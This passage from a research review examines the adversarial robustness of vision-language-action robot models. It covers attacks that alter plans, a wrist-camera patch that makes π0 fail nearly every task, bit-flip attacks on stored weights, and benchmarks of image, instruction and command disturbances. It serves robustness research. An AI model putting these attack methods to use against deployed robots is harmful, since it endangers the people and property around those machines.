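For Alpamayo, the text penalty accounted for most of the increase in silent collisions. Steering increased the share of unchanged texts, but the further rise in silent collisions, from 48.7% to 52.6% (75 to 81 of 154 scenes), could easily be due to chance. The choice of objective hardly affected how often the planned path hit something (91, 94 and 95 scenes), but it did affect whether the explanation gave a reader any sign of the collision.

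The first InstructVLA row is perhaps more relevant to robots. The text stayed identical in 72.5% of cases, even though the attacker made no effort to preserve it. The sentences average fewer than ten words and cover 16 movements, so they have little room to reflect a change. In a sense the plan filtered out the disturbance, but the action still changed. TRAP reports a different mismatch in InstructVLA, where changing the plan did not produce the matching action.

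The evidence for the collisions is weaker than the evidence for the changes in text. The other cars followed their recorded paths, and Alpamayo never got a new image to help it correct its course. The attacks also moved its path by 53 to 70 metres on average, which a simple check on the path might catch. For InstructVLA, the researchers measured the change in the predicted movement, not whether the robot failed its task.

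### Does a change in the plan cause the change in the action?

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh and colleagues report that when they altered the image with FGSM, DeepThinkVLA's plans changed too, and larger changes in the plan went with larger changes in the action (r = 0.44 over 3,000 records). This correlation seems to support the route through the plan. They note that it is consistent with a chain from image to plan to action but doesn't establish one.

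A correlation of 0.44 means that differences in plan drift account for about 19% of the variation in action drift, if the relationship is linear. Even that share may not be causal, because the same disturbed image features feed both the plan and the action. A stronger disturbance would move both, even in a model that ignored its plan completely. The number of records equals 600 episodes at each of the five FGSM budgets, so the researchers may have pooled the budgets. If they did, the larger budgets could produce part of the correlation by increasing drift in both the plan and the action.

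The way they computed the attack is another reason for doubt. They held the clean plan fixed while computing the pixel changes, and let the model write a new plan only afterwards. So they used FGSM to optimise the pixel changes to alter the action directly, and any change in the plan was a side effect.

The sizes of the drops don't match well either. Swapping the object names, the most harmful change to the plan that the group tried, lowered scores by about 8 points on average across the four suites, while FGSM at 8/255 lowered DeepThinkVLA's by about 37. The plan's share of that 37 could be more than 8 points, because a model with a clean image can partly make up for a bad plan, and one with a disturbed image may not be able to. Still, it would be odd if most of the 37 points came through plans that usually named the right object.

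Researchers could settle whether an attack does its damage by changing the written plan with activation patching, using their existing plan-swapping software. They would run the model on the attacked image with the plan it wrote for the clean image, then on the clean image with the plan it wrote under attack. If the changed plan causes the damage, the first run should restore most of the lost success and the second should reproduce most of the loss.

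## Does the type of action head change how vulnerable a model is?

The type of action head affects which attacks work best, but nobody has shown that any type protects a VLA model from deliberate attacks. In one set of tests with ordinary disturbances, a model with a flow-matching head did better than the most similar model with a token head. Flow-matching models also keep working with many more faults in their stored weights. Yet a patch covering about 2% of the wrist camera's image makes π0, a flow-matching model, fail nearly every task it can otherwise complete.

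### How each head passes on a disturbance

A token head picks the most probable bin for each command value, so a disturbance has no effect unless it changes which bin is most probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenVLA gives a probability of 0.50 to the bin for a command of 0.30 and 0.40 to the bin for −0.20, because the arm could pass an obstacle on either side. If a disturbance changes these probabilities to 0.46 and 0.44, the robot moves as before. A slightly larger disturbance that changes them to 0.44 and 0.46 shifts the command by 0.5. If the two bins were adjacent, the command would shift by only about 0.008.

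This gives little protection against a white-box attacker, who can optimize the attack using the smoothly changing bin probabilities instead of the chosen bin, as the UADA patch attack does.

π0-FAST, a version of π0 with a token head, uses tokens that describe the frequencies in a whole chunk of movement, so one wrong token can distort the entire chunk. The model also generates its tokens one after another, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next.

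A regression head has no such threshold. Its last layer computes

a = W·h + b

where h is the list of features it receives, and W and b are learned weights. If a disturbance changes h by Δh, the command changes by W·Δh, so twice the shift produces twice the error. OpenVLA-OFT's head has further layers before this one, so the proportion holds only roughly, for small shifts.

A flow-matching head uses the backbone's features repeatedly. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), for example, the backbone runs once per action chunk, and all four steps that turn noise into movement reuse its output, so a disturbed feature affects every step.

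An idealised case helps to show what the repeated steps can correct. Suppose there is only one correct movement, a*, and let τ be the fraction of the path from noise to movement that the head has already covered. A perfectly trained head then computes

v = (a* − A) / (1 − τ)

With ten steps, the last one starts at τ = 0.9 and adds 0.1 · (a* − A) / 0.1, which moves A exactly to a* wherever it was. An error that affects only an early step therefore disappears. But if disturbed features move the target from 0.30 to 0.35 at all ten steps, the head ends at 0.35, with the full error of 0.05.

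Real flow-matching heads damp differences in their starting noise. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that a change in that noise shrank to 16–38% of its original size by the final movement in π0, and to 4–22% in π0.5. An attacker who alters the camera image changes the features the head receives instead of the noise, so these figures don't show that the heads damp an image attack. When several movements would work, a small early change could also determine which one the head produces.

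### π0 against π0-FAST

Isolating the effect of the action head requires two models that are otherwise identical. π0 and π0-FAST come fairly close because they share a vision-language backbone. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the public versions of both on LIBERO under 17 disturbances: six in the images, five in the output actions, three in the instruction and three in the surroundings. π0's average success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher, which they take as a sign that its type of head is more robust.

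An appendix reports results as the noise in the images and in the commands increases step by step. π0 stayed ahead at nearly every level, and its lead grew as the noise got stronger. The growing lead is better evidence of robustness than the average, because a model that was only better at the tasks would lead from the start, but its lead wouldn't necessarily grow. However, the command noise is added after the action head, so that half of the test doesn't measure how the head handles disturbed features.

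π0's 5.1-point lead over π0-FAST under the disturbances may also reflect its higher success rate without them. Guo and colleagues measured 96.0% for π0 on clean episodes and 62.6% under the disturbances, a relative robustness of 65%. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0-FAST's clean success on LIBERO as 85.5%. With about 57.5% success under the disturbances, its relative robustness would be 67%, slightly higher than π0's. The clean rates come from different test runs, so this doesn't prove that π0-FAST is more robust, but it removes most of the reason to think that π0 is.

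Another set of results puts π0-FAST ahead outright. *StellaVLA* (2026) lists these success rates on LIBERO-Plus:

| Disturbance | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Sensor noise | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Background | 78.5% | 67.7% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Instruction wording | 61.0% | 63.3% |
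| Average, weighted by number of tasks | 53.8% | 62.5% |

Moved cameras account for most of the reversal. π0 still does better under noise, new backgrounds and new lighting, but its lead exceeds the 8.7 points it has without disturbance only when the background is new.

According to *Flex-π* (2026), the released code for the LIBERO-Plus benchmark added parts of file names, such as codes for the camera position, to the instructions in the six categories that were supposed to leave the instruction unchanged. If the runs in the table used that code, some of the gap between the models could also come from how they react to the added text.

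π0 and π0-FAST also differ in training and tokenisation. π0 has a separate action expert, while π0-FAST produces its tokens through the backbone. Their training objectives also change the backbone's weights in different ways. *Beyond Data Scaling* trained a backbone with a regression head and found that it worked well with a new regression head but poorly with other continuous heads. So two models that start from the same backbone may not have equivalent backbones after training.

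The choice of tokeniser also matters. *FASTer* (2025) replaced the FAST tokeniser with another and retrained on LIBERO. Clean success rose from 79.35% to 96.65% with the InternVL3.5-2B backbone, but only from 93.5% to 94.8% with PaliGemma2. A weakness in π0-FAST could therefore come from its tokeniser, or from how that tokeniser works with a given backbone, and might not apply to token heads in general.

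### Changing the head and keeping the training

*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison, varying the action head while keeping the vision encoder, language model and training data the same. Each figure below is a success rate over about 1,000 LIBERO-Plus episodes, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

| Head | Starting weights | Success rate |
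|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | – | 57.7% |
| Regression, small network | – | 79.0% |
| Regression, transformer, four passes | Random | 74.8% |
| Regression, transformer, four passes | Copied from the backbone | 79.6% |
| Flow matching, four steps | Random | 77.4% |
| Flow matching, four steps | Copied from the backbone | 75.2% |

The FAST head scores at least 15 points below every continuous head. Flow matching beats the corresponding regression head by 2.6 points when both start from random weights, but loses by 4.4 when both start from copied weights. The 2.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the flow-matching head with copied weights also has a different internal design, so neither result shows which continuous head is better. Initialisation seems to matter at least as much as the choice between regression and flow matching.

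These rates combine robustness with ordinary skill, so a head that does worse on clean tasks will also tend to score lower here. The comparison also conflicts with the previous table, where π0-FAST scores almost 9 points higher than π0 on the same benchmark. Here the FAST head scores almost 20 points lower than flow matching, so the type of head can't be the only cause of both results.

Less controlled comparisons are consistent with a modest advantage for continuous heads. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA succeeds in 15.6% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression head, succeeds in 69.6%, but OpenVLA-OFT also has a wrist camera and produces actions in chunks. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, three models with flow-matching or diffusion heads (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and CogACT) kept 58% to 61% of their clean success under image disturbances, while OpenVLA-OFT kept 51%. OpenVLA-OFT's head may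 not explain this difference, because some of its loss may come from how the disturbed episodes ran.

These tests all use ordinary or random disturbances, or at most awkward instructions, and none includes a search for the most damaging change to an image.

### A patch aimed at the first step

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) carried out such a search for flow-matching models and argue that the robustness in Guo and colleagues' tests is "largely illusory". *FlowHijack* (2026) had already targeted the steps that turn noise into movement, but it did so by planting a backdoor during training. DRIFT leaves the model unchanged and adds a patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image.

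The attack looks for the patch that most changes the direction the head computes at its first step. If A₀ is the starting noise, o the clean observation and o⁺ the same observation with the patch, the attacker maximises

‖v(A₀, o⁺) − v(A₀, o)‖²

averaged over 696 frames from the Spatial suite. "First step" refers only to how the attacker scores the patch. During an episode the patch stays in view, and its effect on the features reaches all ten steps.

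Tae and Lee ran 400 episodes for each patch and repeated the optimisation with three random seeds. The table shows the average share of clean successes that each patch removed, so 100% means the robot no longer completed any task.

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The patches were 32 pixels wide for π0 and 64 pixels wide (about 8% of the image) for π0.5. The exception was EDPA, which needed a 64-pixel patch to have much effect on π0. When EDPA's developers attacked π0 themselves, they used two patches and reduced its successes by 37%.

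Tae and Lee examined five episodes and found similar failures. With the patch, the gripper closed after about four control steps on average, while the arm was still far from the bowl, compared with about 46 steps without it. The average change in the commands was fairly small, at 8.5% of the largest possible change for π0, but closing the gripper too early is enough to ruin a grasp. Because the gripper command works like an open/close switch, a smooth action head does little to prevent this failure.

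The outcome also changed abruptly with the budget. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel in the patch could move from its starting value, the attack removed at most 8.2% of successes at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and 97% at 0.1.

### Were the earlier attacks unsuited to flow matching?

Tae and Lee say earlier attacks had weak results because they ignored the steps that turn noise into movement. EDPA does ignore them, since it never runs the action head, but the UADA baseline doesn't. Tae and Lee adapted UADA to continuous movements by having it maximise the squared difference between the final clean and attacked movements, with a gradient that runs back through all ten steps. It still removed only 13.2% of π0's successes.

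The difficulty seems to lie in finding the patch. Tae and Lee compared the pixel changes indicated by each step's gradient and found that those for the first and last steps partly oppose each other, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35. Adding the gradients together therefore cancels some of the signal. Scoring the patch on the first three steps instead of only the first lowered the attack's average effect from 99.8% to 77.5%.

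A further test removed the conflicting parts of the gradients before adding them. With five steps, this raised the effect from 77% to 100%. With all ten, the effect rose only from 14.9% to 30.9%, so conflict between the gradients is probably not the whole explanation.

The UADA results on π0.5 support the same conclusion. On the Spatial suite the mean effect was 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three seeds. The spread can only be that large if one patch broke most tasks and the other two broke few. An attack on the final movement can therefore find a strong patch against a flow-matching head, but it usually fails to.

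Earlier attacks made flow-matching models look much safer than they are, even when a token attack was converted to continuous actions. UADA had already reduced the success of OpenVLA, which has a token head, to zero, and DRIFT brings π0, which has a flow-matching head, close to zero, so these results don't show that flow-matching heads are weaker than token heads. To rank the heads, researchers would have to find the smallest attack budget that breaks each one, using the same camera and the best attack for each.

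DRIFT also doesn't show that the weakness is in the head, because its gradients, like UADA's, run through every stage. In one task, 1.7% of the attention from the instruction word "bowl" to the wrist image normally fell on the region where the patch would go. With the patch in place, that share rose to 28–33%. EDPA had a similar effect on OpenVLA, a token model, so at least part of π0's failure may be unrelated to flow matching.

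The patches transferred poorly between models. Patches computed on π0 removed at most 8.9% of π0.5's successes, and patches computed on π0.5 removed 24.7% of π0's. Strong JPEG compression of the images blocked most of the attack outside the Long suite, but an attacker who planned for the compression recovered part of the effect, from 2% to 28.7%.

### Flipping bits in the stored weights

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* studies attacks that change the model instead of its input. To save memory, developers often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, a form of quantisation. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A single flip can change a stored weight by up to 128 steps on a scale from −128 to 127.

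The attacker needs to know the weights and have a few sample inputs. For each bit, the attacker estimates the harm from flipping it as

gain ≈ g · Δw

where g is the rise in the harm score per unit of weight and Δw is the change the flip would cause. The attacker then flips the bits with the largest gains. The researchers made these changes in software and did not carry out the attack on memory hardware.

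OpenVLA's success rate on the Spatial suite fell from 88% to 0% after three chosen flips, and reaching 0% on the other suites took between one and five. For OpenVLA-OFT, one flip in the action head was enough. On Spatial, π0 fell from 70% to 0% after about 100 flips, and π0.5 fell from 93.3% to 0% after 300. Random flips had little effect, and OpenVLA still succeeded in 80% of episodes after 300 of them. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 14 of 20 trials before any flips, in none after 100 chosen flips, and in 16 after 100 random flips.

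As with DRIFT, the apparent robustness of π0 depends heavily on the attacker's objective. An objective that pushed every movement in one fixed direction needed 100 flips, while one that only made movements larger needed about 1,000. A third, the squared distance from the original movement, left π0 at 76.7% success even after 1,000 flips, because its gradient is zero when the search begins. A better objective might need fewer than 100.

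The damping of flow-matching heads does not explain the size of the gap well. The paper's appendix gives a tentative bound in which the repeated steps multiply the effect of a weight change by C = (1 − e^(−μ)) / μ, where μ is how strongly the head pulls different starting points together. If this pull causes the shrinkage of 16% to 38% in π0, μ is between about 1.0 and 1.8 and C is between 0.46 and 0.64. Damping of that size would roughly double the number of flips, but the measured difference on Spatial is more than thirtyfold. The researchers did not verify the bound's assumptions and say that they have not isolated the cause.

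The size of the errors is another reason for doubt. Three flips moved OpenVLA's commands by 0.105, or 62% of their typical size, and every episode failed. Three flips moved π0's commands by 0.363, or 57% of their typical size, yet π0 kept about half of its clean success even after 30 flips. Since the proportions are similar, the difference in success may arise later, in how well the robot recovers or in which part of the movement goes wrong.

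The harmful bits were often outside the head as well. In the token and regression models, many were in an early layer of the language backbone. When the researchers protected only the regression model's head and recomputed the attack, three flips still disrupted the commands. In a separate simulation test, protecting the early layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, kept task success at 60% after 100 flips. Judged by a repair test, the backbone was the better place to protect these models. In π0, most of the chosen bits were in the last layer of the action expert, but protecting 14% of the expert didn't stop the attack.

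π0, which uses flow matching, withstood a few large weight errors better than OpenVLA but many small ones worse. When the researchers stored the weights with only 4 bits, using one scale for each output channel, π0's clean success rate fell from 56.7% to 10.0%, while OpenVLA's fell from 88.9% to 76.7%. They attribute π0's loss to rounding errors that build up over the repeated steps of flow matching.

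Weight faults and input attacks test different things. A weight fault stays in place for every image and instruction, and an attacker can put it deep inside the network, bypassing the encoder. An attack on the camera input has to work through the encoder, and its effect depends on the scene. The number of flips needed to make a model fail mainly reflects how much a few weights control the movement. π0 can therefore need 100 flips to fail and still fail nearly every task when attacked with one small patch.

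### What this means for choosing a head

Together, the comparisons by Guo and colleagues, the DRIFT attack and the bit-flip study don't support a general ranking of action heads by robustness. Sun and colleagues' results favor a continuous head over FAST tokens for ordinary performance, at least with their backbone and training, but give no reason to expect it to protect against an attacker. Flow matching may help a model tolerate a few corrupted weights, but checking the integrity of the stored weights would address that threat more directly.

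Developers also have to test each head with an attack that suits it. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate objective for each type: the probability of the target tokens, the squared error in a regressed movement, or the squared error in the flow-matching direction at the same step. In one example, three other image disturbances matched the attacker's target movements more closely than the paper's own did on recorded images, but failed once the robot was moving. A comparison of heads should therefore count completed tasks as well as errors in single commands.

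The cleanest comparison of action heads would freeze one trained backbone, fit each type of head to it, and attack each combination using that head's own objective. All the heads would then receive identical features from any given image. If researchers also fed the same perturbed features to each head, they could measure how much error each head adds or removes.

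## Which part of the pipeline is most fragile under ordinary disturbances?

Benchmark results conflict. Noise in the motor commands did the most damage in one set of tests, errors in the robot's sense of its own position in another, and a moved camera in a third. All three use random or natural disturbances, so they measure average rather than worst-case fragility, and a part that holds up well in these tests could still be the easiest to attack.

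### Noise in the motor commands

Guo and colleagues rank action as the most fragile of four channels. The table shows their published success rates, averaged over the disturbances in each channel.

| Channel | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands (5 disturbances) | 44.5% | 17.7% |
| Camera images (6) | 62.6% | 29.7% |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8% | 50.6% |
| Instruction (3) | 80.9% | 55.4% |

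In a further test, they increased the noise in each channel step by step, measured as a percentage of that channel's range. Command values run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.05 is 2.5% of the range. At that level π0 succeeded in 52.4% of episodes, and at 0.1 it failed completely. Image noise did serious harm only at much higher percentages.

The image and command disturbances behind the table differ widely in size. The Gaussian noise in the images has a standard deviation of 70 brightness steps, or 27% of the range, while one of the command disturbances is a constant offset of 0.03, or 1.5% of the range. Even equal percentages wouldn't make the comparison between pixels and commands fair.

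The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. Its appendix lists a standard deviation of 0.3 for the Gaussian command noise, and π0 still succeeded in 31.4% of those episodes, but it failed completely at 0.1 in the step-by-step test. One of the settings may be a misprint.

### Do small errors compound?

Guo and colleagues explain the fragility by compounding errors. Suppose a model makes a mistake with a small probability p at each of T steps, and a mistake takes the arm somewhere so unfamiliar that every later command is wrong too. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, and the expected number of bad steps is about

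p · T² / 2

With p = 0.001, a model that does not recover from its errors takes about 5 bad steps in a 100-step episode and 20 in a 200-step episode. If it recovers within k steps, the number is only about p · T · k, which for k = 5 gives 0.5 and 1. Guo and colleagues argue that models trained on fixed recordings are closer to the first case, while models that practise in a simulator learn to correct some of their own mistakes.

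An unfamiliar arm position can be enough to make a model fail. *LIBERO-Plus* changes the arm's joint angles at the start of an episode and leaves everything else alone, so the camera shows the arm's true position throughout. All ten models in its first round of tests lost at least 45 percentage points in success rate, and π0 lost 88.

But π0 recovers from single mistakes more often than the account suggests. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, each command value had a 5% chance of jumping to an extreme. Each command has seven values, so about 30% of commands contained at least one such error, but π0 still succeeded in 52.7% of episodes.

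The constant offset of 0.03 left π0 with a success rate of 23.0%, compared with 63.5% under random noise of up to 0.04 in either direction. This may be because errors in the same direction add up. Over 100 uncorrected steps, the offset would accumulate to 3.0, while the random errors would mostly cancel and leave about 0.23. Steady drift seems to be a bigger problem for π0 than an occasional wild movement.

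Practice in a simulator doesn't automatically help either. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and error. In *LIBERO-Plus*, it lost 60.8 points when the arm started in a new position, compared with 59.9 for OpenVLA-OFT. This is only weak evidence against the account, because RIPT-VLA may have practised only from the standard starting positions.

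### What command noise measures

Guo and colleagues add the noise to the action head's output, so it would alter a perfect head's actions just as much, and the test can't show that the head is fragile. A head that magnified small errors in its input would instead lower the scores for disturbed images and instructions.

Adding noise to the robot's commands tests how much error the robot and the task can tolerate. A bowl can land a centimetre off centre and still be on the plate, but the same error may make the gripper miss the bowl's rim. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on a real arm, models under command noise failed to grasp the bowl and sometimes knocked it over.

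The model's ability to correct errors at later steps also matters, and Guo and colleagues' defence gives some idea of how much. They retrained π0 to give stable movements for disturbed images and instructions, and to cope with the most harmful small errors in its training movements. Success without disturbances barely changed, at 95.5% against 96.0%. The repair formula gives the share of the lost success that retraining restored.

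| Channel | π0 | Retrained π0 | Share of lost success recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | 44.5% | 53.3% | 17% |
| Camera images | 62.6% | 90.0% | 82% |
| Instruction | 80.9% | 88.5% | 50% |

Training on disturbed images and instructions alone raised success under command noise to 48.5%, so success depends partly on the model's ability to correct itself. But most of the loss remained even after training directly on command errors, and doubling the size of those errors during training made no difference (53.2%). This is probably because many tasks can't tolerate errors this large, though a better training method might recover more of the loss. The figure for images may overstate the model's robustness, because it had trained on similar disturbances.

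### A defence that cleans up the camera image

Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, an existing defence that finds and paints over irrelevant image regions that influence the model. It raised π0's success under image disturbances by an average of 4.0 points. The gain was 22.3 points for dead pixels, but success fell by 7.5 points when the colours changed. Across the other three channels, the average gain was 0.0 points.

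Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness to visual disturbances doesn't carry over to other channels. This is expected for command noise, because BYOVLA edits only the image and the noise enters after the model has used the image. The conclusion fits OpenVLA less well, since BYOVLA gained 4.2 points on image disturbances and 7.1 on disturbed instructions, where the image was undisturbed. Removing clutter from the image may have made OpenVLA's tasks easier in general.

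### Seven models and five channels

Chen and colleagues designed their benchmark, LIBERO-MOR, to compare channels under a single procedure. It separates vision from proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles and gripper position. Of its 22 disturbances, ten affect vision, four language, three proprioception, three action and two the environment. Each disturbance has three levels of severity. Every model attempts 40 tasks five times at each level of each disturbance, for a total of 13,200 disturbed episodes, plus 200 undisturbed ones for comparison. The seven models together ran 93,800 episodes.

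The table shows relative robustness, averaged over the models. The last column recalculates each average without the channel's most harmful disturbance.

| Channel | Mean | Range across models | Most harmful disturbance | Mean without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprioception | 54.0% | 41.9–66.7% | Noise in gripper position (39.1%) | 61.5% |
| Vision | 55.4% | 39.5–63.7% | Occlusion (32.7%) | 57.9% |
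| Language | 56.4% | 46.1–68.8% | Distractor clauses (48.5%) | 59.0% |
| Action | 60.8% | 55.1–69.7% | Delayed commands (47.7%) | 67.4% |
| Environment | 73.8% | 67.2–78.8% | Changed weight and friction (69.7%) | 78.0% |

Proprioception, vision and language differ by only 2.4 points, while the models differ by more than 20 points within each channel. Proprioception was the weakest channel for four models, vision for two and language for one. Action wasn't the weakest for any model, which contradicts Guo and colleagues' ranking.

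A single disturbance can change the order. Occlusion covers between 10% and 40% of the image. Without it, the other nine visual disturbances average

(10 × 55.4 − 32.7) / 9 = 57.9%

This would put vision above language, at 56.4%. Occlusion may also be a poor test of the vision encoder's quality. If the soup tin is covered, no encoder could recover its position from that image.

Proprioception's ranking depends even more on one disturbance. Without the noise in the gripper's position, proprioception would move from last place to second, just ahead of action at 60.8%.

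The gripper-position noise is also hard to interpret. CogACT kept 70.9% of its clean success rate with some or all of the robot's readings missing, but only 41.3% with noise added to the gripper's position. Wrong readings may mislead the model more than missing ones do. Or the noise may have affected more than the readings, since Chen and colleagues list it as acting on the robot's state and missing readings as acting on the sensor.

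When all readings were missing, OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA almost never succeeded, while the other four models did about as well as when only a tenth were missing. As with instructions, a model can look robust to missing readings because it hardly uses them.

As with OpenVLA-OFT's losses under mild disturbances, some of π0.5's lost success may come from how the disturbed episodes were run rather than from the disturbances themselves. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of undisturbed episodes, but even the mildest version of every disturbance, including JPEG compression at 90% quality, lowered its success by at least 21 points. Its success also rose from 75.5% with one extra object on the table to 93.0% with five, although clutter is unlikely to help a robot. In Guo and colleagues' tests, extra objects and new lighting each lowered π0's success by less than three points. If all the disturbed episodes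 shared a handicap, every channel would look more fragile than it is, but the order of the channels wouldn't change.

### Moving the camera or the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* groups its disturbances by what they change in the scene or the input. None of them alter motor commands, so the paper can't show whether action is the most fragile channel. The table shows how many percentage points the ten models it tested lost in the first round of tests.

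| Disturbance | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 19–91 |
| Robot's starting position | 60 | 45–88 |
| Sensor noise (mostly blur and fog) | 40 | 10–70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15–61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6–72 |
| Instruction wording | 25 | 14–50 |
| Background texture | 23 | 3–65 |

Changes in camera position and starting position hurt performance far more than the other disturbances. The middle of the ranking is less stable. The final version of the benchmark leaves out task variants that all or most models could solve, and on it the models did better under new lighting (67% on average) than with reworded instructions (63%). The language score also overstates how well the models handle language, because their insensitivity to instructions reduces the effect of rewording.

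Moving the camera does much less harm if the model has another view. The benchmark moves only the main camera. OpenVLA-OFT, which also has a wrist camera, lost 37 points, while a version without the wrist camera lost 79. When the researchers replaced the main camera's image with a black frame in another test, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes using the wrist view alone, but they almost never succeeded when both views were black.

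So the size of the loss depends on both how well a model's vision encoder copes with the new view and what other information the model receives. A second camera doesn't prevent a large loss by itself, since π0 also has one and lost 78 points.

### Why the rankings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in severity, which has no common scale. Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both test "motion blur". Under Guo and colleagues' setting, a mild blur over a 5-pixel square, π0 succeeded in 93.7% of episodes. Under Chen and colleagues' strongest setting, which smears the image over 15 pixels, π0.5 succeeded in 0.5%. Averaging over severity levels doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to choose how strong each level is.

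Testing the same model with different disturbances can reverse the ranking of its parts by fragility. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 disturbances of the instruction and 16 of the image on LIBERO. The table compares average success rates before any robustness training.

| Model | Source | Disturbed images | Disturbed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Guo and colleagues | 62.6% | 80.9% |
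| π0 | Xie and colleagues | 86.4% | 53.5% |
| OpenVLA | Guo and colleagues | 29.7% | 55.4% |
| OpenVLA | Xie and colleagues | 52.4% | 46.4% |

Both models are more vulnerable to language disturbances in Xie and colleagues' study and to visual disturbances in Guo and colleagues' study. Xie and colleagues apparently used milder image disturbances. With Gaussian noise, π0 succeeded in 91.8% of their episodes, against 51.4% in Guo and colleagues' study. Xie and colleagues also made harsher changes to the instructions, including injected orders and strings of gibberish. π0 succeeded in only 3.0% and 2.3% of episodes with two kinds of irrelevant description, but in 91.5% with small changes to the spatial wording. A benchmark's average for language therefore depends mainly on how many of each kind of change it includes.

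The ranking also depends on how disturbances are grouped. Guo and colleagues count lighting and a physical push on the arm as changes to the surroundings. Chen and colleagues count lighting as vision, and a push has more in common with command noise than with a cluttered table. Moving both out of the surroundings category would leave only the extra objects and raise π0's success rate there from 74.8% to 93.1%. Its success rate would then be higher under changes to the surroundings than under changes to the instruction.

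Models also differ in how well they withstand the same disturbance. In Chen and colleagues' tests, UniVLA kept 2.3% of its clean success rate under motion blur, while the most robust model kept 68.6%. Including several models like UniVLA in a benchmark would make vision appear less robust, so an average across models partly reflects which ones the researchers chose.

Rankings from simulation may not apply to real robots. In simulation, Xie and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.0% of episodes with gibberish at the end of the instruction. On a real arm, the model completed 18 of 20 trials without a disturbance but one of 20 with gibberish. It completed 11 with a rotated image and 12 with changing image noise. The real tests covered only two tasks and required new training, so they don't establish a general ranking. However, the fall from 18 to one is too large to be chance.

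Real robots can also face several disturbances at once. *LIBERO-Plus* tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of disturbances, with 2,000 trials per pair. In a hypothetical case where a moved camera leaves 60% of the clean success rate and blur leaves 80%, independent effects would multiply to leave 48%. The measured pairs consistently left less than the product of their separate effects, so testing disturbances one at a time can overstate how well a model will handle two together.

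## What did the study that attacked three models stage by stage find?

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh and colleagues attacked three models, and RD-VLA, the one with a latent reasoning loop, was by far the most fragile. Its success rate fell from 89.2% to 14.8% under image noise that had little effect on the other two, and to zero under a ten-step gradient attack. Which of the other two is more fragile depends on the attack. The study also tested whether errors grow with each pass through the loop, but the attack was too strong for the result to settle the question.

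### The three models

OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters, a regression head and no reasoning stage. DeepThinkVLA has 3 billion parameters and writes a plan, then outputs its movements as discrete tokens. RD-VLA has 0.5 billion parameters and reasons without words.

Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent-Depth VLA*, describe how RD-VLA's loop works. It operates on a scratchpad of eight vectors, which start as random numbers. On each pass, the same block of the network computes a new scratchpad from the old one and from the backbone's output for the current images and instruction:

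s_k = R(s_{k−1}, backbone features)

After the last pass, a few more layers turn the scratchpad into a movement. Because every pass uses the same weights, the user can choose the number of passes without retraining the model. In Tur and colleagues' tests on LIBERO, the robot succeeded in 8.4% of episodes with one pass, 84.1% with four and 92.6% with eight.

Their design puts this loop inside the action head, but Trinh and colleagues count it as the reasoning stage and use "action head" only for the layer that outputs the movement. A weakness in the same loop therefore counts as an action head weakness in one paper and a reasoning weakness in the other.

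### Success rates under each disturbance

Trinh and colleagues disturbed one stage at a time and left the instruction unchanged. The table shows success rates averaged over four LIBERO suites and three random seeds, with 50 episodes for each of the 12 combinations of suite and seed.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Image noise, σ = 0.05 | 90.2% | 93.3% | 73.8% |
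| Image noise, σ = 0.1 | 96.0% | 93.3% | 54.2% |
| Image noise, σ = 0.2 | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 83.8% | 75.0% | 87.7% (transfer) |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transfer) |
| FGSM, 32/255 | 78.8% | 25.8% | 7.3% (transfer) |
| PGD-10, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD-10, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Command noise, σ = 0.1 | 80.5% | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| Command noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |

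(The main text describes PGD on OpenVLA-OFT at 8/255 only, but an appendix also gives the result at 4/255.)

The evidence for RD-VLA's fragility is strong. Its success fell steadily as the image noise increased, and at the highest setting it failed all 150 episodes of the Object suite. The 3.7-point gap between the other two models at that setting could be due to chance.

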